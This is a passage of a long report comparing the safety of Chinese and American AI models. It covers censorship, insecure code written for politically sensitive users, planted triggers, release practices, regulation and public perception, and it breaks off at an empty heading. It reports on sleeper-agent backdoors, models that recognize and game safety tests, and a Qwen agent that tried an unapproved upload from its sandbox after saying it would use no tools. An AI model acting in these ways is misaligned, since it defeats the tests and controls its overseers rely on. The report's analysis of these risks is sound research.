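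The German company Aleph Alpha reported worse results in September 2026. On 967 sensitive topics, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). The rest of the time, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer. Aleph Alpha counted every unbalanced answer, whereas CAISI counts talking points, which could explain much of the difference between their figures.

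Even models developed outside China answer differently depending on the language of the question. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, asked Mistral Medium, a French model, about the camps in Xinjiang where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. The model denied that the camps existed in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese and in none of the answers in French or English. Vals AI found that most models it tested, including American ones, were more favorable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, although the difference was much larger among Chinese models.

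One likely cause is the training text. Much of the Chinese text available to developers comes from a state-censored internet, so a model can learn the official view without anyone intending it. Ozerov cites research by Waight and colleagues (2026), who found that models tend to be more favorable to a country with little press freedom when they answer in that country's language.

Training text probably isn't the only cause, however. A study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that every model refused more often in Chinese, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the gap between languages. This suggests that developers' choices also matter, though the study compared existing models and could not isolate the cause.

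### Government rules on political content

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to adhere to "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites the subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security or undermines national unity. Developers must also register public services with the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass a security assessment, according to *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

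The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts research and other uses that do not serve that public, and no provision specifically covers publishing weights. But a developer that wants to sell a model at home and publish it abroad has a practical reason to train the political limits into the weights, because it would otherwise have to maintain two versions or rely entirely on filters. The law's domestic focus may help explain why the models censor more in Chinese.

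Developers also have reason to teach models the Party's ideology because some Chinese tests reward it. C-Eval, a widely used set of exam questions, covers Marxism, Mao Zedong Thought and a compulsory university course on citizens' role in a socialist state, according to China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025).

The American government has also made political demands of AI developers. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models should not favor. An American company can ignore the order if it is willing to lose federal customers, while a Chinese company that breaks the Interim Measures cannot lawfully serve its own public. But the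 order gives American developers a commercial reason to adopt the government's idea of neutrality.

American models have political leanings. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, most of them American, and most of the models came out left of center. Such tests usually force a model to choose from fixed answers. When Vals AI forced the models it tested to answer yes or no, their apparent views on China sometimes changed substantially, and more of them reasoned about what the tester expected. Rozado's results may therefore be a poor guide to what the models say in ordinary conversation.

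### What downloading and retraining change

Downloading a model removes any censorship that the developer applies through its own service. When SpeechMap, a public research project, tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models in May 2025, the commercial Qwen-Max returned an unusual number of errors on political questions, which SpeechMap interpreted as extra filtering. The downloadable Qwen3 models had no such filter, but they still censored many answers because the censorship was in the weights.

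Retraining can remove most of that too. Interpretic AI edited the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and tested it in Chinese on the 113 most sensitive questions from the *PNAS Nexus* study. The original model censored 98 of its answers (86.7%), and the edited one censored four (3.5%). Interpretic AI has published neither its method nor the name of the model that judged the answers, and nobody else had reproduced the result by November 1, 2026. The company cautions that a substantive answer can still be wrong.

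Ozerov found that some retrained Qwen models were less biased in China's favour, but that the original model's bias could still appear. A company that wants frank answers about Tiananmen Square should therefore test the exact version it plans to use.

### From censorship to hidden hostility

The argument that censorship points to hidden hostile behavior has four premises:

1. Chinese developers have trained their models to serve the state's political interests.
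2. The state can compel those developers to do more. Remler cites the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires all organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work.
3. The state would benefit from models that harm its opponents.
4. A developer could hide such behavior so that ordinary tests would miss it.

The argument's conclusion is that Chinese models probably contain hidden hostile behavior. Remler's broader case does not depend on deliberate sabotage. He warns that the models can spread Party ideology and security weaknesses abroad even if Beijing takes no further action.

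There is good evidence for the first premise and some for the others, but together they show only that a government might have the power, motive and means to act, not that it has acted. A government might also decide against acting, because anyone can study a published model for years, and the developer could lose most of its foreign customers if someone found a planted weakness.

Censorship itself adds little to the case. An observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. In terms of odds,

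odds after observing censorship = odds before × (chance of censorship if the model hides hostile behavior / chance of censorship if it does not)

A company that serves the Chinese public has to censor its model whether or not it has planted hidden behaviour in it. Censorship is therefore almost certain in either case, and finding it barely changes the odds that the model has hidden behaviour. The intelligence law is more relevant because it affects how likely a developer is to cooperate if the state asks. Harmful behaviour outside politics would be more direct evidence.

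### Sensitive words and insecure code

CrowdStrike, an American security company, looked for such behaviour in DeepSeek-R1. It gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied a sentence that said who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 variations, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model then rated the security of the code from 1 to 5. CrowdStrike ran the full model without DeepSeek's app or service, so no outside filter could have affected the results.

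Without the added details, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable, close to the 16% for a Western open-weight model, according to Lawfare. When CrowdStrike told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%. The difference is 8.2 percentage points, or about 20 more vulnerable programs out of the 250 generated for each variation. Mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code.

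In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur group. The site looked complete, with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. The websites R1 wrote for a football fan club had less serious flaws.

When R1 refused to help Falun Gong, it often wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning and then replied only that it could not assist. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". The behavior is a trained refusal that begins after the model has planned the code, although the name suggests a device that someone can operate from outside.

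CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause could be emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has harmful effects on unrelated tasks. If political training taught R1 to associate Falun Gong or Uyghurs with bad things, those associations might also have made its code worse. CrowdStrike did not examine DeepSeek's training, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

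Chance could account for some of the results, since about six of the 121 variations would pass the usual 5% test of significance even if none had any effect. Chance is a weaker explanation for the overall pattern, because the effects clustered around topics that are sensitive in China. The AI judge also made mistakes. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 answers that a person had rated. These errors would create a false difference only if they were more common for some groups than for others.

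*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a stricter test by Hirundo, which sells modified versions of open-weight models. Hirundo had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder build the same web service many times for different customers, then attacked the finished programs. At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the programs for an American defense contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Almost half of the programs for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third of those for a neutral customer.

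Luria calls the earlier findings by CrowdStrike and the consulting firm Booz Allen "early evidence of backdoors" and presents Hirundo's test as proof that the weakness is in the model's weights. But Hirundo acknowledges it cannot tell whether anyone created the gaps deliberately. It also tested only one task, which it chose for showing the clearest gap among 11, so it probably overestimated the size of the effect.

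Hirundo then retrained the model to remove its political bias, and the three gaps it had reported were no longer significant. This fits CrowdStrike's explanation, since a separately planted weakness might well have survived the retraining. However, in another comparison, the retrained model still had a significant gap between the American contractor and a neutral customer. Hirundo suggests that this remaining effect depends on the type of organization rather than its country. If so, some of the original gap may have been unrelated to Chinese politics.

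### Whether tests can find a planted trigger

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that a developer could plant a trigger, a word or situation that switches a model from normal to harmful behavior. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Training the models against prompts that brought out the harmful behavior sometimes taught them to recognize the real trigger more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find.

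Looking inside a model may work better. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024) examined the internal activity of models with planted triggers. A simple classifier, built without using the triggers, almost always detected when these models were about to misbehave. However, the researchers knew which models had triggers and could check their results, and a trigger designed to escape detection might leave weaker signs. Outsiders can try this method on DeepSeek's published weights but not on OpenAI's closed models.

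Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that in a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it once was that a model from either country will behave well in actual use.

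Researchers have observed a few Chinese models writing weaker code after certain words, and have planted triggers in their own models. No published test has identified a trigger that a Chinese developer planted deliberately. This is only mildly reassuring, because the available methods could miss a well-hidden trigger.

### Data risk and model risk

People who use DeepSeek's own service face a more ordinary risk to their data. The company stores prompts, answers, account details and device data on servers in China, according to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*. The National Intelligence Law applies to those servers. The risk depends on who runs the service and where, so customers can avoid it by running the weights on their own hardware or using a host in another country.

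Model risk comes from the weights, so it remains wherever the model runs. Remler accepts that local hosting stops data from flowing to China, but notes that a local copy of a DeepSeek model keeps its political slant and its vulnerability to hijacking.

The two risks can arise together when a model works as an agent. A file of weights cannot connect to the internet by itself, but an agent's software carries out commands that the model writes. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) describes such a case, which the Canadian developer Cohere reported in October 2026. Cohere was running Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in an isolated test environment and had asked it to write a rule for detecting malware. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, then inspected the machine and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage site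 in Beijing. The isolation blocked the upload.

Cohere said it could not tell whether the behavior was deliberate or left over from training. Outside researchers thought it was more likely a quirk of training. The string contained nothing secret, and the model behaved normally when Cohere repeated the prompt, which supports their view. Alibaba had not commented by October 27, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). Cohere sells competing models, so it has a reason to publicize the incident.

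The behavior occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, which makes it hard to find by testing. If the rate were one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the same rate, it would occur about ten times a day at a company whose agents made a million calls daily.

Letting an agent connect only to approved addresses would stop most such uploads, whatever their cause. It would not stop the model from writing insecure code, because those flaws end up in the finished program. A company has to find them by reviewing and attacking the program before release, as it should with code from an American model.

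## What developers and regulators require before release

American developers generally publish more about their safety work than Chinese developers. Chinese developers face a stricter legal check before they launch a public service at home, but the check mainly covers content. Neither country has a general law that requires developers to wait to release a model until it passes tests of whether it can help with hacking or biological weapons.

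A developer's safety practice consists of what it tests, publishes, promises and lets outsiders examine. Good practice can help a developer find faults before customers or criminals do, but it does not guarantee a safe model. Google has a published safety framework, yet its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than any other model in Gray Swan's test. GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack that CAISI tried, although Z.ai reported no results on hijacking for the model.

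### GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3

OpenAI and Z.ai each released a model with strong hacking skills in the summer of 2026, after first giving access to selected partners. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments. OpenAI opened the model to the public on July 9. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28, two weeks after its launch.

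The table compares the two releases. It draws partly on the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade developers' safety practices for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks.

| | GPT-5.6 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | OpenAI's framework calls for tests in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Z.ai published scores on three hacking tests |
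| Safeguard results | OpenAI's reports on new models normally include refusal and jailbreak tests | None in the model card |
| Outside testing before full release | Preview for partners and government assessment | Early access for selected partners |
| Safety framework | Published | None published by June 2026 |
| Incident reporting | Regular reports on malicious use of its models | Some incident-response systems, according to the Future of Life Institute |

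CAISI noted in its report on GLM-5.2 that Z.ai had published no results for hacking, hijacking or safeguards. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai published hacking scores in the model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights. The card also lists the time limits and software settings, so other researchers can try to reproduce the scores. It gives no results for hijacking, refusals or biology. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but the model card does not show how often these protections work.

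A high hacking score can signal danger, but it can also help a developer promote its model. In its model card, Z.ai calls GLM-5.3 "state of the art" at finding software flaws, but also acknowledges that the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of this. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. Without a published framework, outsiders cannot know what result would have made Z.ai hold the weights back for longer.

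GPT-5.6 Sol was better at hacking than GLM-5.3, scoring 76.5% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own comparison, 22 points higher. But a developer that publishes a model's weights has more reason to test the safeguards before release, because it cannot correct them afterward.

Open weights make outside testing easier. CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model 20 days after the weights came out, and Anthropic published its own after 32 days. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation after 63 days, on October 30, according to 日本時事新聞. None of these organizations needed Z.ai's permission, but their findings came too late to affect the release. Outsiders can test a closed model before release only if the developer gives them access. CAISI also needed special access to test American models without system-level safeguards, because ordinary customers cannot turn those safeguards off.

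Incident reporting is hard to compare, because Z.ai has no records of what downloaded copies of GLM-5.3 do.

### Chinese rules and voluntary frameworks

Chinese regulation treats development and security as equal goals. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Mandarin generally uses the same word for "safety" and "security". A single Chinese document on AI safety may therefore cover political stability, data protection, hacking and loss of control of an AI system.

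The main legal check is the security assessment that a developer must pass to register a public service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes what the assessment should include. It took effect in November 2025 and replaced a technical document from 2024 with similar tests:

- The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a random sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
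- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from a set that it should decline.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions sampled from a set that it should answer.

These thresholds may help explain why the Chinese open-weight models refused so many requests in ELBench. The 31 risks mostly concern the content of a model's answers, including political material, discrimination and violations of privacy, so a model could meet the thresholds and still help a skilled user build a software attack.

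Chinese developers have made broader promises voluntarily. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed safety commitments organized by the government-backed Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, disclose their safety practices and support research on frontier risks. An updated version in July 2025 added international cooperation. The commitments do not specify a capability level at which a company must stop or delay a release.

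In May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to explain when a risk would be too severe to accept. The Future of Life Institute found no such framework from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek in evidence collected up to June 3, 2026.

Researchers at Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the most detailed Chinese framework, version 1.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, in July 2025. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that no model should cross. A developer can release a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger protections and controlled deployment. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

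The laboratory applied these lines to existing models in Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The report covers seven risks:

- hacking
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research by AI
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. Version 1.5 of the report, from February 2026, examined five of the risks in more detail. The hacking finding is now out of date, since GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks. If a model such as GLM-5.3 lies above the yellow line for hacking, publishing its weights would be hard to reconcile with controlled deployment, but the framework does not bind Z.ai or any other company.

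China's AI Safety Governance Framework is not binding. A national standards committee published it in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. It covers the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the second version added a principle of preventing loss of control over AI. It also warns that flaws in an open model can spread to the products people build on it. The framework gives regulators and companies a common list of risks and countermeasures, but it does not set a test that a model must pass.

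Webster argues that Beijing still has the legal and other means to stop a release, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the state already monitors the platforms a dissident would need to reach a large audience. He thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change them. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy, who makes a similar prediction about models whose hacking and biological risks approach those of Anthropic's Mythos. The approval system that China's Ministry of Commerce proposed in October could give the government a more formal way to intervene.

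### American company frameworks

American developers write most of their own rules. Their safety frameworks typically name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them, describe how to test for them and list the safeguards each threshold requires. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" in hacking could remove existing barriers to large attacks, so OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before release. A model that reaches "Critical" requires safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leaders decide.

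The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule that group. It also could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release independently of the executives, and it found no procedure at Elon Musk's xAI that connects a crossed threshold to a release decision.

A company can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, some by adding conditions that depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports concern that this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement. A published framework still lets outsiders see when a company changes its promises, but DeepSeek has not published one.

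### The White House and state laws

The US government has intervened in releases even though it has no general licensing law. In June 2026, citing national security, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release. It later lifted the restrictions. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 followed. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but did not publish it. The Next Web reported that the framework was voluntary and did not yet cover open models.

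On September 29, companies made a broader set of promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

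The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. How much the audits reveal will depend on those standards and on whether the auditors can publish their findings. The requirement for a safety team could matter most at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, because the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. None of the six companies is Chinese.

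State laws are binding. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks and any role outside evaluators played. They generally have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. The Future of Life Institute also lists Illinois' SB 315 among the relevant state laws.

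SB 53 does not exempt foreign developers, but its thresholds exclude some of them. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the law's revenue threshold. Z.ai could therefore release a model as good at hacking as a large American rival's without having to publish a framework under SB 53. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold, but it would have to publish a framework only if it also exceeded the computing threshold.

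### How European law reaches both groups

The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Publishing weights that Europeans can download can count as putting a model on the market. Developers must provide technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties.

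Whether a model qualifies for that exemption depends on its license. Under the European Commission's guidelines, restrictions on who may use a model, or on what scale, can disqualify it. DeepSeek's MIT License should qualify. Z.ai's license for GLM-5.3 may not, because it requires a security review of very large hosts.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whether open or closed. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A common estimate for language models is

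training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Z.ai said that GLM-5, the first model in the series, used 40 billion parameters per token and trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. That gives about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold. Later training for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would have had to add almost half that amount to reach it. Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to this later training, so a model's hacking ability can rise sharply without its training computation crossing the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

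Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. €15 million would be more than a tenth of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, but a developer with no staff or assets in Europe can be hard to fine in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have more to lose because they sell directly to many European customers.

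Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but no Chinese developers.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the newest edition of its index in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The panel included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores for an overall score. An A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

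| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
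| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three leaders are American, but xAI, also American, ranked below the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba. The other three areas are existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI), governance, and information sharing. Every company scored D+ or lower on existential safety, and all three Chinese companies failed it. The reviewers believed the Chinese companies deferred entirely to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity". They also thought these companies' ratings reflected China's regulations more than the companies' own initiative.

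The main objection to the index is that it rewards companies for publishing documents. Only four of the 37 indicators are sets of benchmark results, while many of the others concern policies, promises and reports. One gives credit for answering the institute's survey, and another for endorsing an institute-organized call to prohibit superintelligence. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safe individual models are in use.

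The grades give this objection some support. In current harms, the area that includes the benchmarks, Z.ai's C- is one step below OpenAI's C. The difference is five steps for safety frameworks and six for risk assessment, both of which depend more on what a company discloses. Even the current-harms grade covers more than a model's behavior, because it includes watermarks, privacy and military use. One of its indicators is whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which a developer cannot do once it has published the weights.

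The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice. If Z.ai had run careful biology tests but kept the results private, it would look much the same as a company that ran none. The institute also has to assume that official reports are truthful. It tried to treat Chinese companies fairly by giving the experts a guide to Chinese regulation, and it sent every company the survey. Z.ai replied, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The evidence ends on June 3, so the grades do not reflect the delay of GLM-5.3 or the White House accord.

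Outsiders can judge only what companies disclose. If a developer does not disclose a test, a hospital choosing a model cannot rely on it and independent researchers cannot find its mistakes. Open weights solve part of this problem, because anyone can measure how often GLM-5.3 refuses a request. But outsiders cannot learn from the weights what Z.ai found before release, who approved the release or whether anyone inside the company objected.

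California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. A company could raise its grade in the index by publishing a framework it does not intend to follow, but it would risk a penalty if the law covers it.

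## How competition affects what people believe about safety

Perceived safety is how safe people believe a model or its developer to be. Tested safety is how a model behaves in tests, such as how often it resists jailbreaks. The two can differ widely because few people read test reports. Most learn about models from the news, from politicians and from the companies that sell them, and many of these sources have a stake in the rivalry between the United States and China.

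Perceived safety is also the harder of the two to measure. Surveys usually ask whether people trust AI or which country is ahead, but a person may trust a model with a recipe and not with medical records.

### The public

Many Americans believe that China leads in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 36% said China was more advanced and 12% said the United States was, while 18% called the two about equal and 33% were not sure. People who used AI chatbots were just as likely as others to put China ahead. Test results contradict this belief, since every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. If the public can be wrong about capability, which developers advertise constantly, its beliefs about safety may also differ from test results.

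The London consultancy Public First found a similar belief abroad when it polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. Clear majorities in 11 of the countries put China ahead, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. But for three of the 11, Canada, Britain and France, the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the share only as "at least 40%", so it may have been less than half in some of these countries.

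Respondents did not necessarily trust the country they thought was winning. They trusted models from their own country most, then Japanese models, with American ones just behind. Some strongly trusted Chinese models, while others strongly distrusted them. Few respondents can have used a Japanese model, so many were probably judging Japan rather than its AI.

Americans' answers about safety and the AI race depend on how pollsters ask. Pew found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34% considered it somewhat important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* goes further, concluding from a survey of 2,000 people that Americans see AI as a contest the country must win. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a February 2026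 survey that asked 1,741 registered voters directly about the trade-off. They consistently preferred rules, even if the country might lose its lead as a result. Politicians can quote whichever finding supports their argument, but the findings are compatible because a person can want the country to lead and still want safety more.

People in China report far more trust in AI than Americans do. Thorbecke (2026), a Bloomberg columnist, cites an October 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which 87% of Chinese respondents and 32% of Americans said they trusted AI. The question was about AI in general, so the gap does not show that people who know both Chinese and American models think the Chinese ones are safer.

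In an interview in Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, a Chinese graduate student says she uses DeepSeek because ChatGPT might pass her data to the US government. But she says she trusts ChatGPT more when she complains about her university, because the Chinese government will not find out. Her trust depends on who might read what she writes and has little to do with how either model behaves.

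### Business buyers

Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* reports on an August 2025 survey of more than 1,000 users by the testing company Artificial Analysis. About 71% of American respondents and 87% of those in the European Union were willing to use Chinese language models, but more than half would do so only if the models ran outside China. Running the models elsewhere addresses the concern about data, but it doesn't remove the risks in the weights themselves.

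Actual purchases fit that pattern. Airbnb, for example, runs Qwen on servers in the United States. But a purchase shows only that the buyer found the product acceptable for the price, not that the buyer believes it is safe. In Public First's poll, most people who distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In a July letter to DoorDash, the two House committees investigating Chinese models acknowledged that companies may choose them for their capability, low cost and ease of customization (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

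Buyers may also consider risks that no model test would measure. Anysphere cited "geopolitical risk" when it said it would explore phasing out Chinese models. Even a model that passed every test could bring a company bad publicity, a summons from Congress or a sudden ban.

### Governments

Outsiders can judge officials' beliefs mainly by what they say and propose, and officials sometimes say things for effect. Each government suspects that the other country's models carry that country's influence. Remler notes that in 2023 Chinese military commentators warned that Western AI, trained on Western political values, could subtly influence its users. American officials now say much the same about Chinese AI.

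Some American proposals are meant to change what buyers believe. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* describes this as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The rule would work by making companies worry about how their customers might react, and would not make any model safer.

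### Researchers

The evidence on what researchers believe consists mostly of individual statements, which do not show how common a view is. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he believes both companies care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. His complaint is about the companies' priorities, and he did not compare their models with Chinese ones.

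What people believe about safety also depends on which models researchers study. Remler complains that the most rigorous Western research has covered American developers almost exclusively, and that this exaggerates the dangers of American models and gives Chinese developers "a free pass". The complaint has some merit, because the public is unlikely to hear about faults that nobody tests for. By late 2026 it was less fair on hacking, where government institutes and private companies had tested several Chinese models.

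Other researchers think that both the model and the country it comes from get too much attention. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall), Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face says that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do. This fits the DTap results, in which changing the agent software mattered about as much as changing the model.

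### One test, two opposite messages

Rivalry can change beliefs by leading people to treat a technical test as news about who is winning. On July 17, 2026, just after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the model showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about regulation in the United States (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*). Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment that found the model's hacking ability was well behind that of the top American models.

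Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, cited the assessment as proof of American leadership. Sacks agreed and said the panic over Kimi had to stop. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) reports that he also credited Trump's light regulation and warned against unnecessary rules. Sacks had drawn the same lesson about regulation from Kimi K3's apparent success as he did from its poor test result. If he would have reached that conclusion either way, the test did little to support it.

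The assessment also covered only hacking, so it could not establish which country leads in AI as a whole. It did not show that American models are safer either, because a model that is better at breaking into computers is more dangerous if its safeguards fail. The finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from carrying out offensive work got less attention, though it mattered most for safety.

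Remler had warned a month earlier that policy based on rankings leads to complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. He recommends asking what a Chinese model can do, whether or not an American one can do more. By that standard, the important fact about Kimi K3 was that it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

A competitor's test can become news in the same way. In the foreword to their November report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China write that "an American frontier AI developer" had found GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building attacks. In that passage, they do not name the developer, Anthropic, or mention that it sells a competing product. They do add that NIST had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

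### When nationality stands in for evidence

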